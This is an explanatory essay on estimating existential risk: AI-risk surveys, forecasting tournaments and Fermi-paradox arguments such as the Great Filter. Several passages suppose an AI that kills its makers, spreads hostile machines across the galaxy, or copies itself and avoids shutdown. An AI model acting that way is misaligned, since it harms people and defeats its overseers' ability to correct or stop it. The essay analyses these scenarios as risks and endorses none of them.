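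The Bulletin's Science and Security Board sets the Clock each year after consulting a group of sponsors that includes eight Nobel laureates. No formula connects the seconds to a probability. In October 1962, when Kennedy thought there might be an even chance of nuclear war, the Clock stood at seven minutes to midnight, and the Bulletin next moved it back to twelve. The 2026 setting is about five times closer to midnight than the 1962 one, but this does not mean that 2026 was five times as dangerous as the Cuban missile crisis. The Clock reflects a well-informed committee's view of broad trends, and both the committee's members and the dangers they consider have changed over the decades.

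### Who answers

People who attend a conference on global catastrophes are presumably more worried about them than most. Sandberg and Bostrom also left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, and they advised readers to treat the results with caution. They note that people tend to estimate a higher total risk when the possible causes are listed separately, a bias called "unpacking".

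The tournament had a similar problem. About 42% of its experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which treats existential risk as a priority, compared with 9% of its superforecasters. The dropout rate was 51% among experts and 19% among superforecasters, so the experts who finished may have been unusually committed. Participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for germs and nuclear weapons, which may be because they had noticed that civilisation is fragile or because they are pessimists.

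AI Impacts did more to avoid this kind of selection. In 2023 it invited about 20,000 researchers who had published in leading journals or conferences, and mentioned only "the future of AI progress" in the invitation. About 15% took part, and 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey. Researchers who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median as everyone else, 5%. This is good evidence that alarmed volunteers did not produce the result, but it also weakens the case for treating the result as expert judgment.

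*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 models from 33 developers to the same question. The 10% figure adds little to the human estimates, because the models learned from text that people wrote, including discussion of these surveys.

### How the question is put

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part in the AI Impacts survey. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of its questions were written from the perspective of people who already expect doom. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey that let researchers name their own worries, and most named social problems more immediate than extinction. The two surveys' results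 are compatible, because a researcher can think misinformation is the most pressing problem and still, if asked, put the chance of extinction at 5%. But the open survey suggests that few researchers would bring up extinction unprompted.

Small changes in wording also affect the estimates. AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to different versions of its question. In 2023, the version that asked only about catastrophes caused by an inability to control AI got 10%, while the version about catastrophes caused by AI in any way got 5%. These answers are inconsistent, because the second category includes the first and so can't be less probable. AI Impacts also concedes that it can't tell how much of the 5% is for literal extinction and how much is for people surviving without power over their future.

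A much larger effect appeared when the tournament's organisers surveyed members of the public. Some respondents first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then had to answer in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in percentages. AI Impacts replies that somebody who meant 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%, not to 5%, and that researchers who have thought hard about the subject give similar or slightly higher figures. This is a reasonable defence of the 5%, but it would be stronger if someone had repeated the experiment with AI researchers.

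### Why debate did not settle it

The tournament paid participants for persuading one another, but *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side persuaded the other much. The format may be one reason. One participant recalled a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous people, where feedback usually took more than a week. Another doubted that written comment threads suited such complex topics.

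The experiment with 22 people removed most of these obstacles. The groups were small and held video calls, and each could summarise the other's arguments well. Even so, the worried group ended up at 20% and the sceptics at 0.12%. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the many large animals that died out after a more intelligent species arrived, and it was readier to trust a theoretical argument with several steps.

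The 22 also looked for questions whose answers, by 2030, would bring them closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down, but they expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between them. They disagreed much less about a wider range of disasters, including severe loss of well-being, over the next thousand years. The worried group's median for these was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. The worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the sceptics expected this in 2450. Much of the dispute is therefore about how soon the danger will come, which anyone claiming that the risk is rising needs to establish.

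An outsider who can't decide between the two camps has no neutral way to combine their estimates of 20% and 0.12%. The ordinary average is about 10%. The geometric mean, which treats a rise from 0.1% to 1% the same as a rise from 1% to 10%, is about 1.5%.

### No track record

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, point out that forecasters of existential risks get feedback on their accuracy only slowly. If a forecast of extinction came true, nobody would be left to check it. Survival is weak evidence, since getting through a century would favour a 1% forecast of extinction in that century over a 1 in 6 forecast by only about 1.2 to 1.

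One substitute is to compare forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examined 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers are now known. Superforecasters had given an AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. An AI reached that standard in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

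The experts' better forecasts on AI are not a strong reason to trust their higher estimates of risk. Overall, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and a person's accuracy did not correlate significantly with how much long-term risk they saw. The experts expected faster change in both AI and green hydrogen, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen. They expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Most individuals also failed to beat a simple rule that nothing would change, which does well in most years but could never predict an unprecedented disaster.

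### Are guesses better than nothing?

*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that a single probability hides how little people know. It gives the example of a die with a star on one face, no star on two, and three faces that nobody has seen. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1 in 6 and could be as high as 4 in 6. A forecaster who answers "1 in 3" doesn't show that half of the die is unknown. Most of the uncertainty about AI is of this kind, so a range, even an uncomfortably wide one, would be more honest than a single number.

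AI Impacts replies that people cannot avoid guessing. A government that decides whether to regulate a technology or speed it up is already guessing how dangerous it is, and an open guess by thousands of researchers is easier to criticise than a hidden one by a few officials. This is right, and the alternatives are poor. The survival record since 1945 gives only an upper limit of 3.7% a year, which is consistent with nearly every figure in the table. Mathematical models also depend on guesses, for their starting values. The surveys also disproved the common belief that nobody who works on AI takes the danger seriously.

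The differences between estimates may matter less for decisions than their size suggests. Several sceptics in the 2023 experiment considered their own estimates worryingly high. One wrote that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity calls for the same response as a 25% chance, because both are far too high to accept.

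## Does the absence of visible alien civilisations point to danger ahead?

The fate of other civilisations, if any existed, would be better evidence about humanity's future than 81 years of its own survival. The Galaxy has at least 100 billion stars, many of them billions of years older than the Sun. Ships travelling at 1% of the speed of light could cross it in about 10 million years, less than a thousandth of the Galaxy's age. Yet astronomers have found no alien signals, probes or engineering on the scale of stars. This puzzle is called the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who discussed it with colleagues in 1950.

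### The Great Filter

In 1998 Robin Hanson listed the steps that lead from dead matter to a civilisation that spreads through space: a suitable star system, molecules that copy themselves, simple cells, complex cells, sexual reproduction, many-celled life, intelligent animals that use tools, a civilisation like ours, and finally expansion to other stars. If every step were easy, we would see many such civilisations. We see none, so at least one step must be extremely hard, and Hanson called this obstacle the Great Filter. Humanity has been lucky if it has already passed the hard step, but if that step is still ahead, humanity will almost certainly fail to spread, possibly because it goes extinct.

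Suppose that no filter, a filter behind us and a filter ahead each start with a probability of 1/3. The chance of an empty sky is roughly zero if there is no filter and roughly 1 if there is a filter in either place. Seeing an empty sky therefore almost rules out the first possibility and raises the probability of a filter ahead from 1/3 to about 1/2. Looking at the same empty sky for longer cannot show whether the filter is behind us or ahead, because it is equally likely under both.

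Other discoveries could help show whether the filter is ahead of us or behind us. One example would be life on Mars that began independently of life on Earth. If the chance of finding such life is 50% with a filter ahead and 10% with a filter behind, the discovery would raise the probability of a filter ahead from 50% to about 83%. For this reason, Bostrom has said he hopes searches for life beyond Earth find nothing.

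A filter ahead would have to stop almost every civilisation from spreading. If a billion civilisations had reached our stage and none had spread, the chance of spreading would probably be below three in a billion for each. A danger that destroyed 99% of them would still leave ten million survivors. But a civilisation could also fail to spread without dying out. In *Beware future filters*, Hanson allows that people might survive and forever stop anyone from leaving to settle other stars, although they would have to be more than 99% likely to do so.

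### How surprising is the silence?

Equal thirds are a poor starting point if we have good reason to think life is rare. In 2018 Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argued that the Fermi paradox comes largely from treating guesses about the origin of life as measurements. According to *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*, they suggest that estimates of how often life begins are uncertain by more than 200 powers of ten. With that much uncertainty, the average number of civilisations can be enormous even though we are probably alone.

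For example, suppose the Galaxy has 10 billion suitable planets, and that the chance of a planet producing a civilisation could be anywhere from 1 to 10⁻⁴⁰, with every power of ten equally likely. The average number of civilisations is then about 100 million, because the highest chances dominate the average. But for three-quarters of the range, the expected number is below one. An empty sky is therefore astonishing only to someone who looks at the average and ignores the rest of the range.

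This also weakens the evidence for a filter ahead. If we start with an 80% probability of a filter behind us, 10% of no filter and 10% of one ahead, the silence raises the probability of a filter ahead only from 10% to 11%. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord show that nobody knows enough to be surprised by the silence, which removes most of the puzzle, but they do not show that life is rare.

### Counting observers

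Katja Grace argues in *SIA doomsday the filter is ahead* that our own existence is also evidence, and that it favours a filter ahead of us. She relies on the self-indication assumption (SIA), which holds that a possible world is more probable the more people it contains whom you could be. Suppose that in one possible world one planet in a million reaches our stage, and in another they all do. The second has a million times as many civilisations like ours, so SIA raises its odds relative to the first by a factor of a million. But no alien civilisations are visible in either world, so nearly all the civilisations in the second must fail after reaching our stage.

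If we start with an 80% chance that the filter is behind us and a 10% chance that it is ahead, SIA changes the odds from 8 to 1 against a filter ahead to 125,000 to 1 in favour. This shift outweighs the uncertainty that Sandberg, Drexler and Ord rely on. Hanson accepted the argument and drastically raised his estimate of existential risk.

Grace (2010), in *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter*, tested two more principles for reasoning about observers. One gives the same result as the self-indication assumption (SIA). The self-sampling assumption gives that result only for some choices of parameters. Grace grants that all three principles are contentious and that at most one is correct.

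*SIA won't doom you* objects that the argument ignores time. We know roughly how old the Galaxy is, and the sky can be empty either because every civilisation fails or because the earliest ones have not yet had time to spread. These explanations imply very different futures for us. The essay on the simulation hypothesis also objects that SIA favours whichever world has the most observers with our experiences, which could be one where humanity survives, spreads through space and runs vast numbers of simulations of people like us.

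A more basic difficulty is that SIA would favour a crowded universe by the same factor of a million even if nobody had ever looked at the sky. Many philosophers doubt that counting possible people can settle a question about biology. This dispute, like the one over selection effects in the evidence from our own survival, is about how to reason, so more observations may not resolve it.

### AI as the filter

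The astronomer Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, places the filter close to a technological singularity. He expects AI to surpass its makers within decades, whereas a self-sustaining settlement on another planet may take centuries. Almost every civilisation would therefore develop superintelligence while it still lived on one planet. AI-controlled weapons might first escalate a conflict into nuclear war, destroying both people and machines. If that didn't happen, a superintelligence might later kill its makers, for instance with an engineered virus.

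From this scenario Garrett infers that civilisations last only 100 to 200 years after they become detectable. He then checks the figure with the Drake equation, which multiplies the rate at which stars form by the fractions that acquire habitable planets, life, intelligence and technology, and by L, the number of years a civilisation stays detectable. With optimistic values for the biological terms, the number of detectable civilisations in the Galaxy is:

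N ≈ 0.01 L

For L between 100 and 200 years, N is one or two, which fits the failure to find any.

But very different lifetimes would also fit the silence. Garrett notes that biologists often prefer values for the biological terms that are many powers of ten smaller. If their product were 10⁻⁷ instead of 0.1, civilisations could last 100 million years and N would still be 1. Radio searches have also covered very little of the galaxy. With L at 20,000 years and Garrett's own optimistic values, there would be 200 civilisations among at least 100 billion stars. The chance of finding one among the 1,327 nearby stars in a survey he cites would be less than one in 300,000. The silence is therefore consistent with his figure of 100 to 200 years but hardly evidence for it.

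### Would a hostile AI be visible?

Hanson remarked that the disaster ahead cannot be a hostile superintelligence, because such a machine should be visible. Lewis (2015) develops the point in *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter*. A machine that kills its makers to use their planet for something else has reason to take other planets too, and we would see signs of that expansion. Garrett himself observes that machines would be well suited to space travel and could spread throughout the Galaxy.

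Lewis concludes that two popular beliefs, that the filter lies ahead and that hostile, expanding AI is the main danger, each make the other less likely. If the filter lies ahead, such AI is less likely to be the main danger, since the machines would be everywhere. If you are confident that AI is the main danger, you should think that few civilisations ever reach our stage. The argument shows only that an empty sky is no evidence for that danger, not that AI is safe. Intelligent life might be so rare that we are alone, and we might still have only a one-in-ten chance of surviving an intelligence explosion.

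In the online discussion *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, one reader replied that machines might expand at nearly the speed of light. At 99.9% of that speed, a wave of machines would cross the Galaxy's 100,000 light years only 100 years behind the light from its starting point, so observers on the far side would have about a century's warning. At half the speed of light they would have 100,000 years, so the reply depends on the machines travelling close to the speed of light. Other readers pointed out that if such waves were common, one would probably have reached the Earth long ago.

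Another reply is that some machines might stay at home, such as one whose only goal was to stimulate its own reward signal. But if a million civilisations each built a hostile AI and 99% of the machines stayed at home, 10,000 would still spread. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) makes a similar objection to theories in which advanced AI has no reason to expand. Whether expansion is rational depends on the machine's goals, and a machine designed to preserve knowledge or reduce its risk of extinction would have reason to send out at least some quiet probes.

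Lewis's objection does not apply to the nuclear war Garrett describes, because that war leaves no machine behind. To be the Great Filter, though, such a war would have to happen in almost every civilisation and prevent the survivors from ever rebuilding.

### Disappearing without dying

Acceleration could make civilisations invisible without killing them. A year after proposing AI as the filter, Garrett (2025), in *Blink and you'll miss it*, suggested that we can detect only a limited range of technology. Radio signals from a young civilisation are too weak, and an old one may communicate by means that nobody on Earth has thought to look for. If technology K grows exponentially at a rate α, the time a civilisation spends in the detectable range is:

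τ = (1/α) × ln(K_max/K_min)

Garrett guesses that a technology improves a million-fold between becoming detectable and becoming obsolete. That takes about 20 doublings, so this period lasts about 2,000 years if technology doubles every century, 100 years if it doubles every five years, and 20 years if it doubles every year. Assuming a larger improvement would make little difference, since even a 10¹⁵-fold improvement takes only about 50 doublings.

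Garrett has therefore offered two explanations for the same silence. In one, civilisations are destroyed shortly after they develop AI, and in the other, they rapidly progress beyond our ability to detect them. Both involve acceleration, but only the first involves a catastrophe. The second accounts better for missing radio signals than for the absence of large-scale engineering, because a civilisation that used the power of whole stars would give off waste heat however it communicated. Garrett recommends searching for that heat.

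### Cities that have to keep innovating

*Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening* (Wong and Bartlett, 2022) gives the most explicit argument that growth towards a singularity destroys civilisations. It starts from a 2007 finding by Luís Bettencourt and colleagues that many properties of a city rise in proportion to N^β, where N is the city's population and β is a constant. For wages, patents and economic output, as well as crime and disease, β is about 1.2. A city twice as large has about 2.3 times as much of each, or 15% more per person. Roads and electrical cables grow more slowly than population. The proposed explanation for this difference is that people in larger cities have more contact with one another.

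Bettencourt and colleagues used this pattern in an equation for a city's growth:

dN/dt = (Y₀/E)N^β − (R/E)N

Y₀N^β is the supply of resources, R is the amount needed to support one person, and E is the amount needed to add another. If β is above 1, supply grows faster than the amount needed to support everyone, and a growing city's population approaches a finite-time singularity. Long before then, the city would run out of resources and collapse, unless an innovation changed the constants in the equation and started a new period of growth.

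Each such reset only postpones the problem, and the next one has to come sooner. The time available, t, depends on the population at the start of the new period:

t ∝ 1/N^(β−1)

At β = 1.2, a tenfold larger population shortens the interval by 37%, because 10^(−0.2) is 0.63.

| Population compared with the start | Interval if β = 1.2 | Interval if β = 1.5 | Interval if β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 87% | 71% | 50% |
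| 10 times | 63% | 32% | 10% |
| 100 times | 40% | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 times | 25% | 3% | 0.1% |

Wong and Bartlett propose that the internet is turning the world into a single city, with β above 1. In their model, people eventually need new innovations faster than they can develop them, and civilisation collapses or regresses. They call this asymptotic burnout. Disturbances such as climate change, nuclear war or a flood of misinformation could make people fail to innovate in time sooner than they otherwise would.

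The alternative is a "homeostatic awakening", in which a civilisation recognises the danger before burnout, works out how to change course in the time left and gives up unlimited growth. Wong and Bartlett cite the ban on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, the reduction of nuclear arsenals after the Cold War and the moratorium on whaling as small awakenings. Either outcome would explain why we see no alien civilisations, because they would collapse before reaching other stars or lose the desire to go there.

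### Do the intervals add up to forever?

Wong and Bartlett say that when β is between 1 and 2, the intervals add up to infinity, so a civilisation that never missed a reset could last forever. When β is above 2, they say, the sum is finite, so no civilisation can last beyond a certain date. Whether this is right depends on how the population grows from one reset to the next, which they do not specify.

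If the population rises in the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, the intervals are proportional to 1, 1/2^(β−1), 1/3^(β−1) and so on. Their sum is finite only if β is greater than 2. At β = 1.2, the hundredth interval is still 40% as long as the first.

If the population rises by the same factor between resets, the intervals add up to a finite time for every β above 1. With β = 1.2 and a population that doubles each time, each interval is 87% as long as the one before, so the total is 1/(1 − 0.87), or about 7.7 times the first interval. If the first interval lasted 50 years, infinitely many resets would have to fit into about 390 years.

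Their equation fits better with a population that grows by a constant factor before each reset than with one that grows by a constant amount. If we ignore the resources needed to support it, a population that always resets after the same fraction of the time to its singularity multiplies by the same factor in each cycle. At β = 1.2, a reset halfway through that time comes after 32-fold growth. Under this assumption, their claim about β below 2 is too optimistic.

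But at β = 1.2, burnout may be impossible to reach. To shorten the interval from 50 years to one, the population would have to grow 50⁵-fold, or about 300 million times, from today's 8.3 billion to more than 10¹⁸ people. Growth to 10 billion would shorten the interval by less than 4%. For burnout to come soon, β would have to be much higher, or the population would have to include a great many interacting machines. Wong and Bartlett think that contact between machines might raise β, but they call this speculative. AI could also help civilisation avoid burnout by shortening the time needed to innovate.

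### From cities to planets

A city can grow by attracting people from elsewhere, which a planet cannot do. The pattern also comes mostly from comparing large cities with small ones, which doesn't show what happens when the whole world grows. World population has departed from this equation, as it did from von Foerster's, because its growth has slowed since 1968 instead of speeding up. Output or energy use might follow the equation better, but Wong and Bartlett don't test this.

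They acknowledge that their hypothesis requires the urban equation to be correct, contact between people to cause the scaling, a world connected by the internet to behave like a city, and alien societies to behave like ours. They also admit that cities may be peculiar to life on Earth and that there is no evidence yet for their hypothesis.

Even if they are right, we can't tell from the silence how dangerous burnout is. As they point out, astronomers would see the same thing whether nearly all civilisations awaken or hardly any do. They also expect that people would probably survive a burnout and might build cities again, so it may not mean extinction.

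### Collapse and recovery

Civilisations that collapse and recover may be visible only part of the time. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) simulates ten possible futures for humanity, with 200 runs of 1,000 years for each. Each simulated year, technology advances and resources shrink by fixed amounts. Civilisation collapses if resources run out or a random disaster strikes. It then loses some of its technology, lies dormant for some decades and starts again with part of its original resources.

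In the scenario "Living with the Land", for instance, society starts with 600 units of resources and uses 2.5 a year, so it collapses after about 240 years. It lies dormant for a century and recovers only a tenth of its original stock, which lasts 24 years before the next collapse. Over the millennium, it is active about 38% of the time, the lowest share of any scenario.

Civilisation collapses in every run of seven of the ten scenarios, but this is less alarming than it sounds because Blanco and colleagues chose the numbers to match stories about the future and say that they are not based on observation. The two scenarios that never collapse have no random disasters and no loss of resources, so they could not have collapsed. In "Sword of Damocles", the chance of disaster is 0.5% a year, which by itself implies a first collapse after about 200 years on average, close to the simulated result.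 Universe Today's *Which Types of Civilizations Collapse and Which Can Endure?* quotes their conclusion that a civilisation's fate is "less a matter of luck than of design". In the model, this is largely because they chose the settings that determine whether each civilisation collapses.

In most of the scenarios that collapse, how fast people use up resources and what share they recover afterwards matter more than how often disasters happen. Stores of seeds and practical knowledge could therefore be valuable even if they prevented no catastrophe. But the model leaves out extinction. Its scenarios come from an earlier paper with the same main title, *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024), which describes their collapses as not extinction-level.

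Blanco and colleagues' own figures give little support to their suggestion that interruptions like these may explain the silence. If civilisations were active 38% of the time, 380 of every 1,000 otherwise detectable civilisations would still be detectable at any one time, and astronomers would have nearly as much to explain. The model also can't show whether danger rises towards a singularity, because each scenario's disaster rate stays the same however advanced its technology becomes.

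### Would the first civilisation we found be a dying one?

If astronomers do detect a civilisation, it may be in an unusual state. Fewer than 1% of all stars are giants near the end of their lives, but giants are so bright that they make up about a third of the stars visible to the naked eye. Kipping (2025) argues in *The Eschatian Hypothesis* that the first civilisation we detect is similarly likely to be exceptionally "loud", and plausibly in a brief, unstable or final phase.

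A source that is brighter by a factor B can be seen √B times as far away, so the volume of space in which we could detect it is B^(3/2) times as large. If civilisations are loud for a fraction η of their combined lifetimes, the ratio of loud detections to quiet ones is:

loud/quiet ≈ η × B^(3/2)

A civilisation that is loud for a millionth of its time is loud for about four days in 10,000 years. Such civilisations would account for most detections if, during those days, they were more than 10,000 times as bright as quiet ones. If every civilisation has a loud phase like this, each must release about 1% of its lifetime's energy in those few days.

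Kipping gives global nuclear war as an example of a loud event, but one fought with today's weapons would release far too little energy to qualify. The world's whole arsenal would release only about two-millionths of the energy that humanity would use in 10,000 years at the present rate. A war might still stand out in a kind of radiation that civilisations seldom emit, such as gamma rays.

Wong and Bartlett also expect civilisations near burnout to be the easiest to detect. If so, finding a dying civilisation would be weak evidence that most civilisations die that way, just as the many giant stars visible to the naked eye don't show that most stars are giants. Kipping adds that his argument does not strictly require loud civilisations to be unstable.

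### Is the danger near a singularity?

None of this shows that the danger lies near a singularity, because the silence raises the probability of everything that would produce an empty sky by the same proportion. If the 10% initially assigned to a filter ahead is divided into 2% for a catastrophe close to a singularity and 8% for everything else, the silence raises these to 2.2% and 8.9%. A catastrophe near a singularity is still only a fifth of the danger ahead, and its share would be smaller if the machines that caused it were visible from a distance.

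Some of the other possible filters ahead involve no singularity. Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, proposes that intelligent species die out because medicine and contraception lead them to have too few children. His explanation works only if machines don't take their place, and he suggests that the silence means machines never become conscious. The security expert Schneier, in *Existential Risk and the Fermi Paradox*, suspects that technology eventually lets a small group destroy its whole species. Sotos's short lifetimes for civilisations rest on the same danger. This danger grows with technology, but the destruction could come long before machines improve themselves, or even if they never do.

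*Fermi and Lotka* (2018) argues that the filter could be the statistics of survival in a dangerous universe rather than a single hard step. A constant risk can be enough. If it took 10,000 years to settle other stars, and the chance of extinction stayed at 0.2% a year, the cumulative hazard would be 20 and only about two civilisations in a billion would survive. The sky would look the same if every civilisation were safe for centuries and then perished in the last ten years before a singularity.

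Astronomers could distinguish these histories better from remains than from silence. Nitrogen dioxide from industry disappears from an atmosphere like the Earth's within hours or days, the refrigerant CFC-11 has a lifetime of 55 years, and carbon tetrafluoride can last 1,000 years or more. If a planet had carbon tetrafluoride but neither of the other gases, its industry might have stopped within the past few thousand years, although its inhabitants might instead have switched to cleaner methods. Astronomers have found no such planet, but finding many, all with traces of technology slightly beyond ours, would be evidence of a danger at that stage.
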